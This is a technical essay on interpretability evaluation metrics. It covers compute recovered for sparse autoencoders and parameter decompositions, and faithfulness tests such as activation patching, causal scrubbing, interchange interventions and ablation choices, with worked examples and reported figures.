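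| Dictionary | Delta loss (nats) | Published constants | Floor raised to 1.80 | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 0.10 | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| C | 0.05 | 38% | 23% | 26% |

Even the refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03. With the exponent fixed, moving the floor by that much in either direction puts dictionary B's equivalent training compute between 6% and 12%. The exponents are uncertain too. *Chinchilla Scaling* estimated a confidence interval about 50 times wider than the published one for the exponent that determines how compute is split between model size and data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from another of the original plots.

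This is less hopeless than it looks, because errors in the floor and the exponent can offset each other. For a small rise in loss,

$$\text{compute recovered} \approx e^{-\Delta L/s}, \qquad s = g\,(L_0 - E)$$

where $s$ is the slope of the curve, meaning how much the loss falls each time the compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. With the published constants, $s$ is 0.048 nats. A floor of 1.80 with an exponent of 0.239 gives the same slope, and leaves dictionary B with 18%, close to the original 16%. A researcher who has measured the curve well near the original model's loss will therefore get a usable answer even if the floor is wrong.

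Borrowing constants from someone else's models is much riskier, because the loss floor depends on the text and the tokenizer. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) reports a fitted floor of 2.365 nats for models trained on educational web pages. The running example's loss of 2.0 is below that floor, so the formula gives no meaningful answer.

### A tenth of GPT-4

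The best-known compute figure for an SAE comes from Gao and colleagues, who proposed the metric as more natural than loss recovered. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. With the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss expected from 10% of its pretraining compute.

This is consistent with the SAE's 98.2% on loss recovered, since dictionary A has the same score and its spliced model is equivalent to one trained with only 4% of the compute. The conversion was probably easier for OpenAI's researchers than for outsiders, because OpenAI had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup.

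One interpretability researcher has estimated that splicing a state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream at one layer usually makes a model perform like one trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the original compute, or even less. On this estimate, GPT-4's 10% was the best result anyone had reported, and 50% would be surprising for any model that wasn't tiny.

The estimate uses Chinchilla curves and assumes that the models were trained with the compute-optimal split between model size and training data. It is also partly a guess, because many papers don't report the original loss or the baseline needed for the conversion. It predates some of the methods that train SAEs on the model's output, which achieve lower delta losses.

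A rough calculation supports this. Splicing in the residual-stream SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raised the loss by 0.35 nats, from 2.54 to 2.89. Under the published Chinchilla constants, that is equivalent to training with about 11% of the compute. If the irreducible loss for Gemma's text and tokenizer were 2.0, the figure would be 4%.

Other researchers accept that the damage is real, but think that SAEs can still be useful and that we should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks. That seems a fair defence of SAEs as tools, since someone looking for the latent behind one behaviour may not mind poor reconstruction elsewhere. But it doesn't support the claim that an SAE explains 98% of what a model does.

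### Splitting up a whole model's weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report compute recovered for a quite different kind of explanation. An SAE describes activations, whereas their method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits up the weight matrices that compute them. It approximates each matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

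Each piece is the product of two vectors. It responds to one direction in the matrix's input ($V_c$) and writes along one direction in its output ($U_c$). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The hope is that the model needs only a few of these pieces for any given token. A second network estimates each piece's causal importance at each token, from 0 (the model could do without it) to 1 (the model needs it in full). To test these estimates, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply every piece by a mask $m_c$ and run the model with the altered weights:

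$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}$$

If a piece has an importance of 0.3, setting its mask to any value between 0.3 and 1 should barely change the output. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original output under such masks, some random and some adversarial. It also penalises high importances, so that few pieces are treated as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting the embedding and the final output matrix, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 ended up being used, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero per token.

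| Masks | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if the importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

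The second row shows how strict the metric is. The pieces don't add up exactly to the original weights, and the test leaves out the small remainder. This raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, which is equivalent to training the model with 17.6% less compute.

The 82.4% is weak evidence of the explanation's quality, though, because every piece is on for every token, as if an SAE had all its latents active. Random masks also inflate the score, since a piece with zero importance is, on average, still half on. The 11.8% is the fairest figure to compare with an SAE's because it is the score with only the roughly 205 pieces that the method marks as needed.

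Bushnaq and colleagues think their result compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced nearly the whole model while Gao and colleagues replaced one activation. Errors compound when several parts of a model are replaced at once, which counts in their favour.

The two percentages are close, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to read much into that. GPT-4 is vastly larger than the other model and has far more abilities for a splice to damage. The parameter decomposition was trained to preserve the model's output, whereas Gao and colleagues' SAE was trained on squared error. An active latent also doesn't provide the same amount of explanation as an active piece of a weight matrix.

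### Training curves and scaling laws

Bushnaq and colleagues found the point on the original model's own training curve where its validation loss equalled the decomposed model's loss, rather than using a scaling law. This takes little extra work because the curve already exists, and it avoids relying on constants from other models. But it can give a different answer from a scaling law.

One difference is that a training curve follows a model of fixed size. Compute then grows only with the number of tokens, so the Chinchilla formula becomes

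$$L(D) = \left(E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\right) + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The floor is higher because more data can't make up for a limited model. The exponent is 0.28 instead of 0.154. A tenth of the way through its training, the model is too large for the data it has seen, so a smaller model could have reached the same loss with less compute.

If the model in the running example was trained compute-optimally, its size and data terms are in the ratio $\beta$ to $\alpha$, so limited size accounts for 0.14 of the 0.31 nats above the floor and limited data for 0.17. On the training curve, the model spliced with dictionary B is then equivalent to one trained with $(0.17/0.27)^{1/0.28}$, or 19%, of the compute, compared with 16% on the scaling law. For dictionaries A and C, the figures are 6% and 40% on the training curve, compared with 4% and 38% on the scaling law.

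The other difference comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had that benefit, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. A real training curve therefore reaches any given loss later than the formula suggests, which further raises the compute recovered. For a compute-optimal model, both differences make the explanation look better than it is.

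The same rise in loss cancels a larger share of the training compute if the model was trained for much longer than the optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often do this on purpose, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. Suppose the running example's model had been trained on ten times as many tokens. The data term would fall from 0.17 to 0.09 nats, so the last nine-tenths of the training would reduce the loss by only 0.08 nats. Dictionary B's rise of 0.1 nats would more than cancel that improvement, leaving the equivalent of 7% of the training compute instead of 19%.

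The explanation is as good as before, but most of the original model's training compute went toward a small gain. Bushnaq and colleagues warn in a footnote that comparing the metric across models assumes the models were about equally close to compute-optimal.

One way to avoid this problem is to convert both losses to compute using a compute-optimal curve, ignoring how much compute the original run used. For the overtrained model, this gives about 10%. This figure depends on the two losses and the curve, not on how efficiently the developer used the training compute.

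### Compute as a measure of other damage

Researchers who study training data have recently used the same conversion for problems outside interpretability, and their results help show what the metric can do.

Chudnovsky and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens, and varied how often each document was repeated. At the most damaging repeat counts, the loss was only about 2% to 4% higher than without repetition, but this was equivalent to wasting 19% of the training compute for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. An earlier study had expressed such damage as a loss of effective parameters, but they argue that this measure is hard to compare across model sizes and lengths of training.

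Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, so they confined that knowledge to certain parameters during training and then deleted those parameters. They fitted separate curves for biology, for neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and for general knowledge. On biology, the resulting model performed like one trained with about 1% of the baseline's compute. The figure was 62% for the neighbouring subjects and 95% for general knowledge.

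Nobody seems to have published a breakdown like this for a spliced SAE, though it would be useful. An SAE that keeps 10% of the compute overall might keep most of it on news articles and almost none on legal texts or code. An ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute would have the same average loss, but it would probably be weaker than the original model on all three.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also ran a removal experiment, keeping models from learning medicine by hiding medical tokens during training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, matched the medical-text loss of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. When they dropped whole medical documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. They checked the compute figure against exam scores, and the filtered models scored around chance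 on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in other subjects.

So a very low compute figure did go with a real loss of ability in this case. The 7,000 is less certain, because the models covered only about two orders of magnitude in compute and that estimate depends on extending the baseline's curve well below the smallest model.

### Cost, and curves with few points

Critics usually complain that compute recovered takes too much work. Loss recovered requires only the SAE and the model, while compute recovered also requires knowing how smaller or less trained models perform, and a precise scaling law is hard to get.

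Defenders reply that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include some. The curve also has to be made only once per model, and any number of SAEs can then share it. If most SAEs reduce the equivalent training compute to between 1% and 10% of the original, the curve has to be accurate mainly in that range. Three training runs at 1%, 3% and 10% of the original compute would use 14% of it in total. An outsider studying a frontier model still lacks the compute for this, but the developer may well have done such runs already.

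A single training run can also provide a lot of points. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared models with and without certain dangerous knowledge, and needed a compute figure for each subject. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the baseline model's loss about 100 times during its training, at equal intervals.
2. Fit a power law to these losses, combining the runs from all random seeds.
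3. Invert the curve to find the training step at which the baseline would have reached the altered model's final loss.
4. Divide by the step that the same curve gives for the baseline's own final loss.

The last step takes both numbers from the fitted curve, rather than using the true length of the baseline's training, so some of the error in the fit cancels out.

Their power law has no floor, so they can convert any positive loss, including one lower than the baseline's, which gives a ratio above 1. Shilov and colleagues also left the floor out. Omitting it causes little error when the rise in loss is small and the slope is right. In the running example, a curve with no floor and the same slope at a loss of 2.0 gives 2%, 13% and 36% for dictionaries A, B and C, compared with 4%, 16% and 38% with the floor.

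Fitting a curve to few points is a more serious problem. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimated three constants from six models, and Shilov and colleagues estimated two from four. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of about 0.32, a 1% error in the distance from the floor changes the compute figure by about 3%. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, the same error would change the figure by about 6.5%. They treat their percentages as estimates and trust the overall pattern more, which seems right for SAEs too. The difference between 4% and 40% is meaningful, but the difference between 10% and 12% probably isn't.

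To avoid extrapolation, a curve for converting SAE losses to equivalent training compute should include the original model and at least one model weaker than the spliced one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the models used for the fit and the models being predicted.

### Different sites in the model

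Some researchers also objected that compute recovered isn't comparable across sites. Splicing an SAE into an attention output hardly affects the loss, so the SAE looks excellent there whatever its quality.

Using the published Chinchilla constants, splicing the layer 13 attention SAE into Gemma-7B leaves a model equivalent to one trained with 96% of the original compute. For the residual-stream SAE at layer 20, the figure is 11%. But deleting the attention output altogether would still leave 90%.

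One can rescale the compute figure relative to deletion, just as loss recovered rescales delta loss. The attention SAE loses 4% of the compute where deletion loses 10%, so it recovers about 59% of the compute that deletion loses. For the residual stream, deletion leaves almost none of the compute, so the SAE's score stays at 11%.

The residual-stream SAE recovered 98% of the loss and the attention SAE 61%, but rescaled compute reverses their order. The attention score hardly changes because the losses are all small and the curve is almost straight over that short distance. The residual-stream score collapses because the huge loss after zero ablation no longer inflates it. However, rescaling makes scores depend on the choice of ablation again at sites like the attention output, where a milder baseline would give a different score.

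### Models with further training

Most models that people use are trained further to follow instructions, and it isn't obvious what their training compute should be compared with. Their loss on web text no longer measures what developers trained them to do, and post-training may even have raised that loss. The simplest solution is to splice the SAE into the base model and use the base model's curve. That works only if the SAE also suits the base model, and it ignores whatever post-training added.

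Benchmark accuracy could replace loss. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) used it to measure the benefit of letting a model look things up in its own pretraining data. For the science and engineering questions in the MMLU exam benchmark, the paper fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against compute, running from 25% (guessing) to about 95%. Looking things up raised one model's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.0%, which would otherwise have required five times the compute.

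The same curve can also convert a drop in accuracy into equivalent training compute. If a splice lowered a model's accuracy from 72.0% to 63.8%, the spliced model would match the accuracy of a model trained with about a fifth of the compute. The curve would have to come from smaller models with the same post-training, since post-training can change accuracy by itself.

The equivalent compute would also depend on the subject. Looking things up was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.5 on average in the humanities, but by more than 9 in MMLU's miscellaneous category. The effect of a splice could easily vary as much between subjects, so a single accuracy-based figure for a chat model would need to be reported with the subjects tested.

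## Faithfulness under intervention: whether the explanation predicts the effect of changes

Suppose a network receives two signals, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and computes "a and b", which is 1 only when both are 1. In the data, a and b always agree, and each value occurs half the time. A researcher proposes that the network copies a.

| a | b | Occurs in the data | Network's output | "Copy a" predicts |
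|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, this explanation matches the network's output exactly, so replacing the network with it would give a delta loss and KL divergence of zero and a compute recovered of 100%. But if we set b to 0 and leave a at 1, the network outputs 0 and the explanation predicts 1. Anyone who used the explanation to edit the network, or to predict what it does on a new kind of input, could get the wrong result.

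Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give two conditions for a faithful explanation. One is agreement. If an intervention changes an output logit by $\Delta\ell$ and the explanation predicted a change of $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, then the two must be close:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. The other is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for the altered state. "Copy a" clearly fails on agreement when b alone changes. But the network never saw a = 1 with b = 0 in training, so its output there could be an accident, and a defender of "copy a" could say that the test was unfair.

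For every metric in this section, an intervention often has to put the network in an unusual state to expose a wrong explanation. The more unusual the state, the weaker the result is as evidence about how the network normally works.

### Scoring a circuit

The most common intervention score measures how much of a behaviour a circuit can produce. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers measure the behaviour as $g$, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". One way to score a proposed circuit, called activation patching, has three steps:

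1. Run the model on this clean prompt, store its activations, and record $g_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for instance one in which Mary gives the drink, and record $g_{\text{corr}}$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activations of the circuit's components with the stored clean ones, and record $g_{\text{patch}}$.

Asiaee writes the normalised score as

$$\text{recovery} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}\right)$$

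If $g$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 3.2 after patching, the circuit recovers 7.2/8, or 90%, of the behaviour. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so it also depends on its baseline. The clip turns any value above 1 into 1, so a circuit still scores 100% if it favours "Mary" much more strongly than the original model does.

Under the explanation "copy a", the circuit is the signal a. Suppose the clean input has a = b = 1 and the corrupted input has a = b = 0. Patching the clean value of a into the corrupted run gives the network a = 1 and b = 0, so it outputs 0 and the circuit's recovery is zero.

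Many researchers instead run the model on the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. The circuit's components then recompute their activations from partly replaced inputs, whereas patching sets those activations to their stored clean values.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit score checks which components matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests claims about both. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. The method swaps activations between inputs in every way that the hypothesis implies should preserve the model's behavior.

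Suppose a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second, component D checks whether either condition holds, and nothing else matters. Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. B's activations can't be swapped this way, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. D's activations can be, because each input meets at least one of the two conditions.

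The full procedure makes as many such swaps as possible at once:

1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each signal that the hypothesis treats as important, pick a random input on which the interpretation gives that signal the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the signals that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, pick any random input. All the unimportant signals that feed one component come from the same input.
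4. Repeat this further upstream, matching each important signal to the input picked for the component it feeds, until every path reaches the model's input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, compare it with the correct answer for the reference input, and average the loss over many repetitions.

The researchers reported the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

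$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the model's outputs to the wrong inputs. It is higher than the loss of a well-calibrated guess that ignores the input, because the shuffled outputs are confident predictions made for other inputs.

We can score the "copy a" hypothesis by accuracy instead of loss. Under this hypothesis b doesn't matter, so we replace it with the b from a random input. When a is 1, the replacement b is 0 half the time, and the network wrongly outputs 0. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling would give 50%, so the hypothesis recovers half of the gap between 50% and 100%. The correct hypothesis, that both signals matter, recovers all of it.

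A vague hypothesis also scores well. If someone claims only that the output depends on the whole input in some way, there are few swaps to make, so little can lower the score. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific, much as an SAE's fidelity is impressive only at a low L0.

Redwood Research also points out that the method tests only whether a component groups inputs the way the interpretation does. A component that computes "not a" splits the inputs into the same two groups as one that computes a, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them. Because the score compares average losses, errors can also cancel, as they can in delta loss. The researchers chose the average because matching the full distribution of losses would require explaining the model's noise as well as its skill.

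### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the output unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention makes a swap that should change the output in a particular way and checks whether it does. Interchange interventions belong to causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose as a foundation for interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. In this theory, an explanation is an algorithm that people can understand and that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level details.

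Consider the task of deciding whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. A natural algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two answers. To test whether a network stores the left answer in a certain part of a layer:

1. Pick a base input, such as one where both pairs match, so that the correct output is "true".
2. Pick a source input, such as one where the left pair doesn't match.
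3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give its left-pair variable the value from the source input. It now compares "false" with "true" and outputs "false".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the chosen part of the layer with its activation on the source input.
5. Check whether the network also outputs "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two outputs match:

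$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}_{\text{network}}(\text{base}_n,\text{source}_n) = y_{\text{algorithm}}(\text{base}_n,\text{source}_n)\,\big]$$

The explanation "copy a" scores 75% because it correctly predicts the network's output for three of the four combinations of base and source. It fails when we swap a from a source with a = 1 into a base with a = b = 0. The explanation predicts that the output will change to 1, but the network still outputs 0.

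In early work, researchers had to guess where the network stored each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, because they might miss a real causal structure by testing the wrong locations. Distributed alignment search, a later method, learns the location. It trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping certain rotated coordinates and then rotating back produces the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

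This makes the test easier to pass. Suppose we rotate the two signals into

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and swap only $u$. On real inputs $v$ is always zero, so swapping $u$ from a source with a = b = 1 into a base with a = b = 0 sets both signals to 1. The network outputs 1, as "copy a" predicts. All four combinations now match, and the IIA is 100%. The rotation has found the signal that a and b share, and the network does copy that signal on real data. But every swapped value comes from a real input, and real inputs never differ in b alone, so this test can't expose the original mistake.

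### What to put in place of the removed signal

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) warns that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. For example, suppose the two-signal network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which equals "a and b" on all four input combinations. We keep a = 1 and ablate b. Zero ablation gives an output of 0, so a alone seems useless. Mean ablation sets b to 0.5 and gives 0.5, a value the network never normally produces. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

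Redwood Research favors resampling, arguing that it best matches what researchers mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that the component carries no information relevant to the task, and resampling tests this directly because it breaks only the link between the activation and the current input. They rarely mean that the model would work with any value in place of the activation, since a huge value would break almost any model.

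Zero and mean ablation can also hide a component's importance by removing its variation. For example, a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, might normally rely on modules 1 and 2 but fall back on module 3 when module 2 is off. If module 2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout. Module 3 takes over, and module 2 seems not to matter. Resampling gives module 2 a wrong but active value, so module 3 does not take over and performance drops.

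Another option is to train the model for the test. Madsen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so replacing a word with the mask gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. When they change internal variables, they keep the edits within the range of observed values. This is a good solution to the validity problem, but most interpretability researchers study models that others trained in the ordinary way.

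### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, and automated search methods use them to select which connections to keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the right circuit gets the best score. It compared circuits of equal size, so a circuit couldn't score higher just by keeping more of the model.

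Their main faithfulness score for a circuit $S$ under an ablation $a$ is the negative KL divergence from the intact model's output on a set of validation prompts:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

They then measured behaviour separately on 100 other prompts. The behavioural score $Q$ is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. On one task, Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of acceptable answers. The model has to complete the end year of a period, and any year later than the start counts. A score misranks a pair of circuits, B (better) and W (worse), if

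$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

The first experiment didn't involve any search method. Geng and colleagues took circuits that researchers had already identified by hand in four small language-model tasks, and made variants by replacing between one component and 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. They also did this for ten semi-synthetic models with known mechanisms. This is how often the score misranked pairs of variants in the four language-model tasks:

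| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the score ranked pairs of circuits slightly less accurately than chance. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on behaviour. But zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the original IOI circuit with its variants, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

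The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. Geng and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds per task and compared the circuits that the same method had found. Across the four language-model tasks, the score misranked the following shares of pairs:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average behavioural loss under resampling |
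|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Even with resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Changing the score didn't help much. Under resampling, with the four methods pooled, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the difference in logits and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

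The last column of the table makes the resampling result less alarming. With 100 test prompts, a one-point difference reflects the answers to a single prompt, so many of these mistakes are choices between nearly equal circuits. The losses under zero ablation could be much larger, averaging 11.75 points for Edge-SP.

The behavioural test also uses resampling. $Q$ comes from running the circuit with everything outside it resampled, which gives resampling an advantage over the other ablations and affects how to read both tables. The 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling often rank circuits differently, but not that resampling is right. When both scores use resampling, they come from the same kind of run on different prompts, so their disagreement must come from sampling noise or from the difference between KL divergence and answer agreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge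 that a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged.

Some independent evidence supports $Q$. In the ten semi-synthetic models, the circuits with the known mechanism agree with the intact model on 97.3% to 100% of answers. The published IOI circuit agrees on 99%, but the published Docstring circuit agrees on only 34%.

### Restoring the missing signals

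Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to its components, so the circuit might score well because it works well with the altered inputs rather than because it contains the real mechanism.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of the search methods' circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a behavioural gap of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the intact model's signals in the connections that the circuits leave out, trying up to 50 random subsets per pair. A subset counted as a repair if restoring it gave the better circuit the better score on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

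Geng and colleagues repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, and the median repair at that level involved 17 connections. A circuit's score can therefore depend on a few supporting signals from outside it. Geng and colleagues suggest that search methods should record such signals and test whether their sources belong in the circuit.

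The experiment shows that context affects the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that context caused the original mistakes. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some restorations might reverse a ranking by luck, although testing on held-out prompts reduces this risk. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. In addition, half of the selected pairs came from resampling, and 49 of those 50 were repaired. For those pairs, the behavioural ranking came from runs with the same distortion as the faithfulness ranking. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a new score, partly because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute for itself.

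### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

All the tests so far use a fixed ablation or a random one. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the worst one. In their parameter decomposition, a piece of the weights with importance $g$ should tolerate any mask $m$ between $g$ and 1, that is,

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

For an adversarial ablation, an optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ step by step to increase the KL divergence from the original model.

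| Optimisation steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving every token in the model's 50,277-token vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the optimiser had found masks that produced a far larger KL divergence, using only pieces that the explanation had marked as fully or partly removable.

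Removing all the pieces an explanation marks as unnecessary and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test, because two pieces can have opposite effects that cancel. Removing both then changes nothing, even though the model depends on each of them and removing either one alone would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a way to cheat on this test. The decomposition can include a separate piece of weights for every text in the dataset, which gives the right output on that text and is marked as important only there. With all the other pieces off, the output is perfect on every text, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. Turning on some of the other pieces would expose the cheat.

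The stricter test also matters for combining explanations. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one text and a second set explains its behaviour on another. If unneeded pieces are harmless in any combination, both sets together will still work on both texts, and researchers can build an account of the whole model from small parts. Without that guarantee, one set might interfere with the other.

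The weaker test can also make a computation look much simpler than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket after "u , v", where it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. They searched for a small set of pieces that works with the rest switched off and found a set of 14, but it failed completely under adversarial ablation. The 14 include some of the main steps, since removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046, but the real computation involves many more pieces.

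Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation should withstand every possible ablation. If a model stores many circuits in superposition, the ones not in use each add a little noise to the output. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each change a logit by +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3. An optimiser that switches off only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, which could easily change the prediction, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model was using all 1,000 circuits.

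They suggest considering which ablations someone would make in practice. A person who removes a model's knowledge of biology would apply one mask to many texts, and that mask is very unlikely to line up the noise in the worst way. An explanation that fails only on masks nobody would use may be good enough. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't account for the figures in the table, because the optimiser had to use the same values of $r$ for all 128 texts in the batch and so couldn't tailor the ablation to the noise on one text. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that much better results are possible.

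They also tried a more practical test, using the explanation to plan a change to the model. They found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked as intended. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked an easy case in which few pieces seemed to be involved.

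### Maps that can align anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. If a network stores a variable in a curved or tangled way, a more flexible map might be needed to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task perfectly. The theorem makes five assumptions:

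- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, so the network only has to preserve the information in the input and be able to produce each answer. Each activation contains the whole input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from it and store the result in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can choose an activation that makes the later layers output whatever the algorithm would.

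Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps on a small network that compares two pairs. With rotations, the pair-matching variables had seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third. With the flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer seemed specific to the early layers. IIA exceeded 80% even on a network with random, untrained weights.

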